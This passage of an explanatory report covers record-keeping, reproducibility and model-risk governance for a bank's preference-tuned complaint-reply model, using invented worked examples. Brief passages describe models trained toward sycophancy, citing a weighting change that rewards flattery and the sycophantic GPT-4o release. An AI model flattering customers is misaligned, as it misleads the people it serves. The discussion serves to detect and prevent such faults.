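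Amazon's cloud service, AWS, leaves more to customers, who can keep the weights, write their own training loop and log runs in MLflow, a widely used experiment tracker. HKU SPACE's *Tracking and managing assets used in AI development with Amazon SageMaker AI* describes a lineage view that links a deployed model to its training data, settings and evaluation criteria. AWS would suit the bank because it offers DPO for many open-weight models. But the lineage view can cover only what the bank puts into the service, so the bank would still have to link the dataset to its annotators and guidelines itself.

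### The bank's run record

The bank runs its training in-house and can fill in every field. These details are also invented.

| Field | The bank's entry |
|---|---|
| Run | Run 7, 9 to 10 June 2026, started by the head of the tuning team |
| Earlier runs | Run 6, abandoned on 8 June: with β at 0.02, replies began admitting fault in almost every case |
| Starting and reference model | The downloaded 8-billion-parameter model for both, with its checksum |
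| Reward signals | RM-3, weight 1.0. A program subtracts 1.0 if the reply lacks the case number or exceeds 250 words; code version 12 |
| Prompts | 12,000 complaints with names removed: 70% fees, 30% fraud. None from the test set |
| Answers | Four per complaint; temperature 1.0; limit of 400 tokens. All 48,000 saved, with a separate score from each signal |
| Method and settings | PPO; β 0.05; learning rate 3 × 10⁻⁷; one pass; seed 108 |
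| Code and hardware | Version of the training code, list of library versions, eight graphics processors of a named type |
| Interventions during the run | None |
| Checkpoint | Fourth of six. The sixth had a higher reward, but reviewers found its replies repetitive |
| Test results | Reviewers preferred the tuned model's reply to the starting model's on 192 of 300 new complaints (64%): fees 142 of 210, fraud 50 of 90 |
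| Objections | One of four testers thought the replies still admitted fault too readily |
| Decision | The head of complaints approved the model on 22 June, only for drafts that staff check before sending |
| Fallback | The untuned model, kept ready to use |

The entry for Run 6 explains the choice of β. Without it, somebody might lower β again and repeat the failure. Writing "None" under interventions is also useful, because a blank could mean either that nobody intervened or that nobody filled in the field.

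The bank should have software fill in the settings, versions and checksums when the run starts, and have people add their reasons and objections before approval. It should then sign the record so that later changes can be detected. Even with a complete record, the bank may not be able to reproduce the same weights, because training runs vary, but it will have the inputs it needs to try.

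## Retraining a model from its records

Suppose an auditor asks the bank in 2028 to show that the record of Run 7 explains the model in use. If the bank retrains the model from the snapshot, code and settings, it will almost certainly get different weights. Whether that counts as a failure depends on which of three standards the bank has to meet.

| | Exact reproduction | Statistical reproduction | Behavioural reproduction |
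|---|---|---|---|
| What must match | Every weight, to the last bit | Test scores, within the normal spread of reruns | Conduct on specified tests |
| Records needed | The full run record, plus the order of the data and how the processors divided the work | The snapshot, code and settings, plus scores from several reruns | The tests, their pass marks and the original model's answers |
| Main cost | Slower training | Several training runs | Reviewers' time |
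| Best use | Finding a bug, or checking a record in detail | Telling whether a change in data or settings made a difference | Replacing a model that is lost or withdrawn |

A model trained on quite different data could pass the bank's behavioural tests, so a pass is weak evidence that the records are accurate. Even models with identical weights can give different answers, because the software that runs them adds variation.

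### Where the differences come from

Computers keep a limited number of digits for each number in a model and round after every addition. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if the computer adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, reports that adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders gave 102 different totals.

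A graphics processor splits long sums among its cores, so anything that changes the split can change the total. A common explanation for varying answers is that the cores finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab showed that this isn't the cause when a model is only writing answers. Servers process several requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the software splits its sums. Users can't control how many other people are sending requests, so they can get different answers to the same prompt. (Training also has a backward step, which works out how to change each weight, and there the order in which cores finish can matter.)

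To measure the effect, the company asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely next token. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City". After the company rewrote the software so that batch size no longer affected the sums, all 1,000 answers were the same. With this change, a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26 to generate 1,000 short answers. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) soon reported reducing the average slowdown from about 62% to 34%.

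In reinforcement learning, a small difference grows. Changing one word of an answer can change its reward, then the weights, and then every later answer. Zhu, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Different Parallelism, Same Bits*, ran the same text through a model twice and, in one run, changed one number for one token by the smallest possible amount. The probabilities of later tokens then differed between the runs by 69% to 91% of the usual difference between the program that writes answers and the program that trains on them. DPO is easier to repeat because it trains on stored answers instead of generating new ones.

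Timing also causes differences between training runs. As Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* explains, a synchronous system can't begin calculating weight changes until every answer in the batch is finished. Asynchronous systems avoid the wait by generating answers while training continues, so the weights may change partway through an answer. According to Machine Learning at Scale's *Your RL Training Loop Is a Distributed Systems Problem*, the system can then discard the answer, finish it with the old weights or continue it with the new ones. Setting a random seed doesn't control which answers are affected. The bank should either make the trainer wait for every answer to finish or log which version of the weights produced each part of each answer.

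A recorded seed does not guarantee the same random numbers on different hardware. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) point out in *OPEN-1B* that an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA graphics processor and an Apple one produce three different sequences from the same seed.

Software versions and settings matter too. *Rollout Cards* (2026) cites a case in which rewards diverged between versions 0.8.1 and 0.8.3 of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, even with the same seed. It also found default settings that differ silently between three popular training libraries. One of them, TRL, offers five incompatible variants of the GRPO algorithm, so "trained with GRPO" isn't an adequate record. In another case it cites, researchers changed only how the loss is averaged over answers of different lengths, and their model scored 7.3 points higher than a comparable one on a 30-question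 mathematics competition, a difference of only about two questions.

### What it costs to make two runs identical

The training library verl has a mode for repeating a run exactly. According to Hu, Huang and colleagues in *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training*, this mode has to control the random seeds, the mathematical operations on the processor, the effect of batch size, the order of requests, and which server handles each request. Training in this mode is typically 10% to 30% slower. It can be much slower still if the run uses a reward model, because verl then has to score answers one at a time. The bank's Run 7 would be one of these slower runs, with 48,000 answers to score.

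Hu and colleagues recommend the mode for debugging, testing code changes and research, but not for production. It doesn't work for agents that use outside tools, because the tools' response times vary between runs. Some operations have no repeatable version, and the software only prints a warning when a run uses one. The full test in their documentation compares two five-step runs of a 0.5-billion-parameter model, so the bank would have to check for itself whether an 8-billion-parameter run is repeatable over hundreds of steps.

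Engineers also use "bitwise consistent" for a different goal, which is to make the two programs inside one run give every token exactly the same probability. The cost of this has dropped quickly:

- vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* reported a run that was 2.4 times slower.
- Jiang (2026), in *IsoExec*, got the overhead down to 25%, with steps of 1,534 seconds instead of 1,225.
- Zhu and colleagues, in November 2026, needed 0.98 to 1.04 times the normal time. They kept some sums whole on one processor and converted others to integers, which give the same total in any order.

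Matching may make training more stable. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, ordinary training went well for about 220 steps and then collapsed. The model's accuracy on a mathematics competition fell from 34.3% to 2.2%, while the matched version reached 36.7%. Zhu and colleagues ran each version only once, but *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) also found that small numerical disagreements can cause collapse by themselves. Jiang saw no meaningful improvement in rewards, but stopped after 50 steps, which may have been too early to see one.

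This kind of matching still doesn't guarantee that two runs end with the same weights, because Zhu and colleagues' guarantee covers only the probabilities, not the calculation of weight changes. Jiang's system does, however, produce a checksum of every setting known to affect rounding, which is useful for the run record. If two runs have different checksums, the bank knows they didn't do the arithmetic in the same way.

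All these methods assume similar hardware, and the bank may not be able to rent the same processors in 2028. Donaghy and colleagues designed their software to give identical results on ordinary processors and on NVIDIA and Apple graphics processors. They had to fix the order of every sum and limit every processor to what the least capable one could do. Training took about five times as long as with standard software.

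### How much scores vary between runs

If the bank cannot reproduce a training run exactly, it needs to know how much results can differ between runs that correctly follow the same procedure. Several 2026 studies measured this by repeating the same training.

*SD-Search* (2026) trained a model to answer questions using a search engine and repeated the training with five seeds. The share of exactly correct answers averaged 42.8%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. A rival method averaged 40.4% with the same spread and scored lower on every seed, so the difference is probably real. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) compared three nearly identical reinforcement learning runs, whose averages ranged from 20.2% to 21.8%, also with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. One run used a different learning rate, which may have widened the range. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) found that DPO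 produced an average gain of 0.089 over five seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.010, on the specialised task of describing a model's internal states in words.

These spreads are small, but they can easily be larger than the improvements developers report. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) at first compared training recipes after running each only once. Repeat runs of the same recipe then varied by about twice the error bar people usually quote, which covers only the choice of test questions. Without repeat runs, the paper argues, developers are comparing recipes with a measurement whose precision they haven't checked.

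### Testing a sixth run against five

In an invented test, the bank repeats Run 7 five times with different seeds soon after approving the model. It scores each result out of 100 on the same complaints and gets 71.2, 70.4, 72.1, 69.8 and 71.5. The mean is 71.0 and the standard deviation is 0.91. The range for one more run is

mean ± t × standard deviation × √(1 + 1/n)

where n is the number of runs and t comes from a standard statistical table. For five runs and 95% confidence, t is 2.776, so the margin is 2.776 × 0.91 × 1.095, or about 2.8. A sixth run should therefore score between about 68.2 and 73.8.

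The common range of two standard deviations either side of the mean, here 69.2 to 72.8, is too narrow because five runs give only a rough idea of the true spread. It would wrongly flag about one good rerun in seven. With the same standard deviation, the correct margin would shrink from 4.5 points after three runs to 1.9 after twenty. The formula assumes that scores follow a bell curve, which nobody can confirm from five results.

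If the auditor's rerun in 2028 scores 67.5, the bank should investigate, because a faithful rerun would land that far from the mean only about one time in 40. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, advises suspecting a changed library or script before the seed. The bank can start by retesting the original model's saved weights, which takes little compute. If they also score 3 points lower than in 2026, the test has probably changed and the training may be fine.

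A score of 70.6 would pass, but it wouldn't prove that the records are complete, because the bank could have lost a few hundred comparisons and still scored within the range.

### When averages match but answers differ

Two models can have the same score and treat customers differently. Suppose the test has 210 complaints about fees and 90 about fraud, and each model handles 213 of the 300 well:

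| | Fees | Fraud | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 168 of 210 (80%) | 45 of 90 (50%) | 213 of 300 (71%) |
| Retrained model | 155 of 210 (74%) | 58 of 90 (64%) | 213 of 300 (71%) |

The bank would see the change if it recorded results by category, but two models can have identical results in every category and still differ on individual complaints. Each model fails on 87 of the 300 complaints, so if their failures don't overlap, they disagree on 174, more than half.

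Little research directly addresses how often this happens. The nearest evidence is *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), which trained three models in five ways on mixtures of political views, with three seeds each. The examples stayed the same, but the models' agreement with Democratic positions varied from seed to seed. The least stable combination of model and method varied about six times as much as the most stable. A general ability test might not have detected this variation.

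For behavioural reproduction, the bank should therefore save the original model's answer to every test complaint and compare each with the new model's answer. It should set limits in advance for the conduct it cares about most. For example, it could require that no more than 2 of 100 replies to disputed payments admit fault without evidence. It should also run each model more than once, since the Feynman test shows that even the same model's answers can vary.

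### When the judge is no longer available

If a supplier withdraws a rented model judge, as its contract may allow, the bank can still retrain its reward model or run DPO because the snapshot contains the judge's 6,000 verdicts. Saved verdicts are better for this purpose than a live judge, which might give different verdicts the second time.

Saved verdicts are less useful if the judge scores answers during reinforcement learning, because a rerun soon produces answers that the original run never did, and these have no saved scores. Tests that use a judge have the same problem. The bank still has the old scores, but it can't score a new model on the same scale.

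A replacement judge may score responses differently from the original, so the bank should compare the two while both are available. It could run both judges on the same 500 pairs, in both display orders, and record how often they agree for each type of complaint. If they disagree often, the bank should rescore all its saved models with the new judge before comparing any of them with a retrained one. With an open-weight judge, the bank can avoid most of this work by keeping a copy of the model and software that can run it.

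### What fully open pipelines offer

Some developers publish enough for outsiders to try retraining a model. Donaghy and colleagues list Olmo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, among those released with their weights, training data and recipe. Somebody with enough computing power could follow the recipe and train a similar model, but rounding would make its weights slightly different. Outsiders could therefore attempt statistical or behavioural reproduction of Olmo, but couldn't use the final weights to prove that the developer followed the published recipe exactly.

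OPEN-1B, which the company Gensyn trained, goes further. Its release includes:

- the complete pretraining dataset, in an order that doesn't depend on the number of processors
- the training and evaluation code
- a checkpoint for every 100 steps of a run with about 81,000 steps
- a checksum of the model's state at every step
- a tool that repeats any single step on one ordinary computer and checks the result

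Gensyn plans for many outsiders to check different steps until they have covered the whole run, so no one is expected to repeat it all alone. The September 2026 report describes this plan but gives no results from outside auditors. The checks also rely on Gensyn's proprietary library of mathematical operations, which makes them somewhat less independent.

This openness made training so slow that OPEN-1B was trained on only about a tenth as much text as Olmo 2 1B, and it does worse on standard tests. It also covers only pretraining, so it has no comparisons, annotators or reward model. Lambert noted that no open model has fully public preference data, so the bank can't copy a public example of the whole process it needs to document.

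### Is retraining too expensive to require?

The objection is right for the largest models. Even OPEN-1B, with 1.6 billion parameters, took almost a month to train on 48 processors. That is about 34,000 processor-hours, or £85,000 at an assumed £2.50 an hour. Requiring companies to repeat such runs routinely would mostly waste money.

Preference tuning is much cheaper. If Run 7 took 24 hours on eight processors, a rerun would cost £480 and five would cost £2,400. A DPO run on the bank's 20,000 comparisons would need only about two processor-hours. Reviewers would cost more than the computing. If they spent five minutes on each of 300 complaints for each of the five models, at £30 an hour, they would cost £3,750. The bank can afford this for an important model, but it may not want to pay every time it changes a setting.

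Cheaper records can answer many of the same questions:

- **Final weights.** These take up about 16 gigabytes, and the bank should always keep them. With them, it can test how the old model behaves without retraining anything.
- **Checkpoints that can resume training.** These also need the optimiser's running totals, so each takes about 112 gigabytes for the language model alone. The bank could repeat the stretch from the third checkpoint to the fourth, which became the final model. An error before the third checkpoint would carry over unnoticed.
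- **Saved answers and scores.** The bank could train again on the 48,000 answers from Run 7 without generating new ones. Generation took 48% of each step in Jiang's ordinary runs, so this could save nearly half the time. It would check the weight updates, but not whether the model really wrote those answers.
- **A rerun of the reward model only.** This takes 625 steps and checks whether the recorded comparisons lead to a reward model like RM-3.

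None of these can replace the five full reruns as a measure of normal variation, and if a rule required only saved weights, the bank could not tell a faulty record from an unlucky seed. Requiring identical weights, on the other hand, would slow every run to answer a question that seldom comes up. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) argues that exact reproduction is now an engineering problem with a known overhead, and that the main decision is which parts of the pipeline need it. For the bank, a reasonable minimum is saved weights and judge outputs for every model, and five reruns for any model whose replies reach customers. It should do the reruns soon after approval, while the same processors, libraries and judge are still available.

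## Fitting the records into model-risk management

These records won't protect anyone unless somebody reads them, decides whether the model is good enough to use, and can stop its use if it isn't. Banks already have a system for this, called model-risk management, which they developed for models used in tasks such as scoring credit applications.

A bank keeps an inventory of the models it uses or is building. Developers write down what each model is for, then build and test it. Before its first use, a validator assesses whether the model performs as expected and what its limits are. Staff then monitor it, because products and customers change. Throughout, the bank needs what US supervisors call "effective challenge", which is criticism from people who understand the model, are independent enough to be objective about it, and have enough standing to get it changed. A junior analyst who reports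 to the head of the tuning team would probably lack the necessary independence and standing.

### American guidance

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, issued SR 11-7 in April 2011. It was the main American guidance on model-risk management for 15 years. On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2. The same text is attached to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), or Bulletin 2026-13.

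Regulators expect the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026) to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance isn't binding, and a bank won't face supervisory criticism just for departing from it. Regulators can still act if a bank manages a model poorly and this leads to a breach of the law or an unsafe practice.

SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves each bank to choose suitable controls for them. FINOS, an industry consortium, thinks the agencies decided that SR 11-7 was the wrong framework and wanted to consult banks before choosing another. It doesn't interpret the exclusion as approval of generative AI.

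The exclusion divides the bank's pipeline oddly. The tuned model and the model judge generate text, so they are outside SR 26-2. The program that checks the length of replies is also outside it, because simple rule-based software doesn't count as a model. But the reward model doesn't generate anything. It uses a statistical theory, the Bradley-Terry model, to give each reply to a complaint a numerical score, which fits SR 26-2's definition of a model quite well. One could object that it is only a component of a generative system and that nobody bases a business decision on its scores. Both readings are defensible, so the bank shouldn't design its inventory around the distinction.

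In April the agencies also said they planned to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". On 12 June the Daily Record (2026) still described the request as a plan, although unnamed sources said regulators were already asking banks how they used AI. It is unclear whether the agencies have issued it since.

### The examiners' frameworks

Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) took an OCC risk report in May as a sign that guidance for banks was coming. On 4 November, the OCC instead published a framework for its own examiners, Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026). Following an executive order, the OCC uses "super intelligence" for the technologies it used to call artificial intelligence. The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, which SR 26-2 excludes, and its covered uses include customer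 service.

The law firm summary Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes several points that bear on preference data:

- Data governance may cover quality, lineage, access and retention.
- A bank may consider new data created through prompts, outputs, logs, feedback or synthetic generation, as well as the data it puts into a system.
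- The inventory may link a system's permitted uses to its owner and provenance.
- A bank may assess each use before deployment and when a material change occurs.

Annotators' comparisons fit "feedback" reasonably well, and the judge's verdicts could count as synthetic data. The framework sets no requirements, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Examiners can still use it to choose their questions, so a bank would be unwise to ignore it.

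State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026). In September their umbrella group, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, published a set of questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners inspecting AI. It covers state-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbank financial firms, according to the announcement carried by Targeted News Service, and it includes generative AI (PYMNTS, *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists*, 2026). By November, state regulators were making AI part of routine supervision and telling firms more concretely what documentation they expected, according to PYMNTS's *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (2026).

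### Britain, Canada and Singapore

The American documents matter to the invented bank only if US agencies supervise part of it, such as a branch. Its home supervisor is the Prudential Regulation Authority, whose statement on model risk, SS1/23, took effect in May 2024. SS1/23 is mainly for banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. It doesn't exclude generative AI, and its definition of a model covers qualitative outputs, so a tool that drafts letters can count. It calls for banks to keep an inventory of their models and to tier them by materiality and complexity.

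Canada's Guideline E-23 takes effect on 1 May 2027 and explicitly defines models to include AI and machine learning. The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed separate guidelines on AI risk in November 2025. They cover generative AI and AI agents and include an inventory of AI uses. A bank operating in Singapore should check the latest text, because a consultation draft can change.

The British and Canadian approach is easier to apply to preference tuning than the American one, because a bank can put the reward model and the tuned model through the same process. A bank in the US can do the same voluntarily.

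### An inventory entry for the reward model

RM-3 needs its own listing because the bank permits its use for tuning any model built on the same base to answer complaints about fees and fraud. A fault in RM-3 could affect all of those models, and a validator who examined them one at a time might approve every one. SR 26-2 treats this as aggregate risk, which arises when several models depend on the same data, assumptions or methods. Listing only the tuned model, and treating everything else as part of it, is simpler and is enough for a reward model that the bank uses for one run and then retires.

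RM-3 therefore needs its own entry, linked to every model trained with it. The model judge needs one too, because it made 30% of the comparisons and the bank may also want to use it in tests. The preference dataset and the guidelines aren't models, but the entries should link to them. The program that checks replies can stay in the run record.

| Entry | Owner | Tier | Linked records |
|---|---|---|---|
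| Complaint-reply model from Run 7 | Head of complaints | 2 | Run record, RM-3, base model |
| RM-3 | Head of the tuning team | 2, matching the most consequential model trained with it | Snapshot, base model, permitted uses |
| Model judge | Head of the tuning team, with a named contact at the supplier | 2, for the same reason | Version, prompt, snapshot |
| Downloaded base model | Head of the tuning team | 2, for the same reason | Checksum, licence, developer's documents |

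The head of complaints owns the tuned model because the complaints department is responsible for what customers receive. A manager in the same department should own the guidelines, since these define a good reply. If the tuning team owned them, it could rewrite them to make its own results look better.

Neither owner should validate the models, because the tuning team wants its work in use and the complaints department wants its backlog cleared. The bank could appoint a validator from its risk department and give that person the authority to delay a release. Internal audit would then check that the process works, but would not repeat the validation. SR 26-2 divides the work in the same way.

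### Setting tiers by consequence

The OCC suggests that banks may classify a system by what could happen if it fails, how much agency the bank hands over, and how closely people oversee it, instead of by its technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model limited to internal drafting. The bank could use three tiers:

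- Tier 1: customers receive the output without a check, or the system can move money or influence a credit decision.
- Tier 2: customers receive the output after a member of staff approves it.
- Tier 3: only staff see the output, such as tags for sorting complaints.

The model from Run 7 belongs in tier 2 because the head of complaints approved it only for drafts that staff check before sending. The protection this gives depends on how carefully they check. Suppose the tool drafts 40,000 replies a year and 2% of them, or 800, wrongly admit that the bank was at fault. Customers would receive 80 of these if staff catch 90%, but 400 if staff are busy and catch only half.

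The bank can measure the catch rate by putting drafts with known errors into the queue and intercepting any that staff approve. If the rate is low, the bank should treat the tool as tier 1, regardless of what is written on the approval form.

### From records to validation questions

SR 26-2 divides validation into conceptual soundness (the design, assumptions and data), outcomes analysis (comparing outputs with real-world results) and ongoing monitoring. Most of the records already described help with one of these.

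| Validator's question | Records that help to answer it |
|---|---|
| Do the comparisons measure what the bank wants from a reply? | Both versions of the guidelines, raw scores, written rationales |
| How consistent were the verdicts? | Second opinions on 1,000 pairs, the judge's verdicts in both display orders |
| Is RM-3 suitable for this use? | Test results by category, known biases, permitted uses |
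| Why does the tuned model behave as it does? | Reward signals and weights, saved answers, the abandoned Run 6 |
| Would the same recipe give a similar model? | Scores from the five reruns |
| Does the tuned model do its job? | Reviewers' choices by category, testers' objections, real outcomes |
| Does it still do its job? | Staff edits to drafts, catch rate, repeat complaints |

A validator should challenge at least one result in the record of Run 7. Reviewers preferred the tuned model's reply on 50 of 90 fraud complaints, but if they had no preference, they would still pick it at least that often about one time in six. The result for fees, 142 of 210, is far too strong to attribute to chance. The validator could reasonably approve the model for fees and withhold approval for fraud until the bank has done more testing. If the true preference rate on fraud is 56%, the bank would need about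 540 fraud complaints to have an 80% chance of distinguishing it from 50%.

The annotators' preferences are only a stand-in for good service. When a model's design relies heavily on expert judgement, SR 26-2 recommends quantitative outcomes analysis to evaluate that judgement. A preference dataset consists almost entirely of such judgement, and the bank doesn't know whether its customers want the same things as its annotators.

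The bank could test whether the tuned model reduces repeat complaints by giving staff its drafts for a random selection of complaints and the untuned model's drafts for the rest, then comparing how many customers in each group complain again. This would answer the question more directly than any amount of further annotation. If the bank hopes to reduce repeat complaints from 12% to 10%, it needs about 3,800 complaints in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 40,000 complaints a year, that would take about ten weeks.

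For monitoring, the OCC framework mentions both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. A small random sample can easily miss rare events. If the bank checks 300 drafts and finds none that wrongly admits fault, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, or 400 drafts a year. The bank should therefore also search all the drafts for phrases that admit fault.

### Changes that trigger revalidation

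The OCC suggests that banks reassess after a "material change" but leaves them to decide what is material. Small changes to a preference-tuned system can have large effects, so banks should list in advance which changes trigger a reassessment instead of debating each one just before a release.

| Change | What the bank does before using the new model |
|---|---|
| New version of the guidelines | Compare verdicts under the old and new versions; if they differ by more than chance explains, retrain and revalidate the reward model |
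| New judge, judge version or judge prompt | Run the old and new judges on the same pairs; revalidate the reward model before adding new verdicts |
| New reward signal, or any change in weights | Test the combined reward, then revalidate the tuned model in full |
| New base or reference model | Revalidate both the reward model and the tuned model in full |
| New type of complaint, or less checking by staff | Reconsider the tier and test the new use |
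| More comparisons under the same guidelines and judge | Repeat the reward model's tests by category; revalidate in full only if a result leaves its normal range |
| Monitoring results outside the agreed limits | Restrict the model's use until somebody finds the cause |

The comparison of the bank's guidelines needs a control group, because people change their minds even when their instructions stay the same. In the small study of repeated judgements described earlier, participants changed 26% to 41% of their verdicts. If 30% of verdicts change under version 3, the new guidelines may have had no effect. The bank should have annotators re-judge 300 old pairs under version 2 and another 300 under version 3. If the shares of changed verdicts differ by less than about seven percentage points, the difference could easily be due to chance.

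Exempting small changes in the reward mix from validation is risky, because the effect of a change depends on how close the competing replies' scores already are. In the invented example of the customer who wrongly blamed the bank for a lost payment, the agreeable reply outscores the honest one once the weight on customers' ratings exceeds 0.4. A rule that exempted changes of up to 0.25 would let the bank raise the weight from 0.3 to 0.5 without new validation, and training would start to reward flattery.

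If the list of triggers is so long that every change leads to weeks of review, engineers will be tempted to describe their changes as minor. The amount of review should therefore depend on the tier, and software should automatically compare each new run record with the last approved one and flag the differences. SR 26-2 accepts that a bank may have to use a model in an emergency before validation is complete. The bank should then tell users about the model's limitations, and restrict its use or monitor it more closely.

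### Bought models

A bank that buys a finished model can't fill in most of this inventory. SR 26-2 acknowledges that suppliers may withhold code, data or methods, but still applies model-risk management principles to vendor products. Sound practice includes understanding a bought model's design, development data and performance, as well as validating the model and monitoring its results. A bank that customises the model should also document, justify and evaluate its changes. These expectations don't formally cover generative models, but they are a sensible starting point for managing them.

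The rules on suppliers may change. In November 2026 the agencies gave the public more time to comment on proposed guidance, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026).

Suppliers of large AI models generally disclose little about their data. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which university researchers compile, scores major developers out of 100. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in the December 2025 edition, although the researchers had also changed the indicators and added companies. Training data was one of the subjects developers were least open about. The index covers much more than preference data, so even a supplier with a high score might not tell a bank who judged the answers or what guidelines they were given.

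Independent Banker's *AI risk management guides for community banks* describes a framework that suggests questions for vendors about the data behind a model. The Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, a version of NIST's framework adapted for finance, includes a matrix of risks and controls (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). A bank could add its questions about preference data to that matrix so that it asks the vendor before signing a contract.

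If the supplier refuses, the bank has to rely on substitutes, none of which gives it the same information:

| Record refused | Substitute | What the bank still won't know |
|---|---|---|
| Annotation guidelines | The bank's own tests of conduct it cares about, such as admitting fault | What the developer was trying to reward |
| Who or what judged the answers | Test results for different groups of customers and types of complaint | Whose preferences the model learned |
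| Reward signals and their weights | Advance notice of changes, with the same tests on every version | What caused a change in behaviour |
| Any access to training records | A report by an independent assessor who has seen them | Anything the assessor didn't examine |

SR 26-2 also mentions benchmarking against other models as an alternative where evaluating a model's theory isn't practical. The bank could send the same complaints to two suppliers' models and have staff review the cases where the models disagree. However, two models can share a fault, especially if one was trained on the other's answers.

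A contract can give the bank a fixed model version, notice before the supplier retires it, and prompt reports of known problems. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* warns that a supplier contract is only part of risk management, because the bank must still control what happens to the model's outputs. For complaint replies, staff approval matters more than any clause about the supplier's data security.

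### How much suppliers should disclose

Suppliers have good reasons to keep preference records private. Guidelines and reward mixes are expensive to develop and easy for competitors to copy. Someone who knew a reward model's weaknesses could use them to manipulate the tuned model. The comparisons may contain private conversations, and contracts with annotation firms may forbid suppliers from sharing them.

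They can also argue that the records wouldn't help much. A validator can't read a million comparisons, and most of them would have nothing to do with late fees. A few hundred tests on the bank's own complaints would probably reveal more about the risk to its customers. This argument seems right for raw comparisons.

Testing is a weak substitute for information about how the supplier trained the model, because tests find only the problems that somebody thought to look for. OpenAI had full access to its own records and still released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, because its release tests didn't measure sycophancy. A bank using that model would have known even less, but if OpenAI had told customers that it was adding users' ratings to the reward, the bank's validator would have had an obvious reason to test for sycophancy.

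Many banks may also rely on the same few suppliers. If each bank runs its own tests without seeing the training records, they could all miss the same fault. Having one assessor examine the records for several banks would reduce that risk and take less of the supplier's time than answering each bank separately.

The bank should therefore press hardest for information that helps a validator but reveals little to a competitor: the types of reward signal, who or what judged the answers, known weaknesses, test results by category, and advance notice of changes to any of these. It has little need for the raw comparisons or the exact weights. For a tier 2 drafting tool, it could accept some refusals to disclose if the supplier provides a fixed version and notice of changes. It shouldn't buy a tier 1 system on those terms unless its own tests are extensive and it can switch the system off without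 stopping the service.

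## Correcting models trained on faulty or withdrawn data

A bank may learn that some of its comparisons are unusable only after the model is in service. Annotators get comparisons wrong through inexperience, inattention, bias or unclear context, and some falsify them, according to *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously* (2025). The bank may also find that it has no licence for some comparisons, or a customer may ask it to erase them. In each case it needs to:

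1. identify the comparisons and keep them out of new training runs
2. follow the lineage graph to every model they reached
3. estimate how much they changed each model
4. choose a remedy
5. record the decision and the reasons for it

### Tracing annotator P-17's comparisons

Suppose the contractor reports in September 2026 that it has removed P-17, who made the late-fee comparison, for pasting answers into a chatbot and copying its choices. The bank searches for the pseudonym and finds 400 comparisons, 2% of the dataset. Nobody knows when the copying started, so the bank treats all 400 as suspect. It blocks them from new snapshots but doesn't delete them yet, because it needs them to measure the damage.

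Following the links forwards, the bank finds:

- RM-3, the reward model trained on all 400
- the complaint-reply model from Run 7 and its five reruns, all tuned with RM-3
- a smaller, cheaper model that the bank trained to imitate 30,000 of the tuned model's replies

The smaller model is the easiest to miss. Its training data contains replies but no comparisons, so a search for P-17's work would find nothing. The bank knows the model is affected only because it recorded where the replies came from. The bank should also check whether P-17 judged any of the pairs used to test RM-3, because that would make the 74% test result less reliable.

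P-17 may also have given customers' complaints to the chatbot's operator. The complaints contained no names, but their details could still identify people. Companies must currently report a personal data breach within 72 hours unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk, as KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explains. The bank should deal with this possible breach before it considers retraining any model.

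### How much 2% can change a model

If the chatbot chose between answers at random, replacing 2% of genuine annotators' verdicts with its own would lower a 73.1% preference for answer A to 72.6%. The fitted difference in reward between the two answers would fall from 1.0 to about 0.98, which hardly matters.

But the 400 comparisons may not be spread evenly across subjects. If P-17 specialised in stolen cards and made 400 of the bank's 1,000 comparisons on that subject, the preference for A there would fall to 64% and the difference in rewards to 0.57. Chatbots usually judge better than a coin toss, but their mistakes can share a bias, such as favouring longer answers, and then they don't cancel out.

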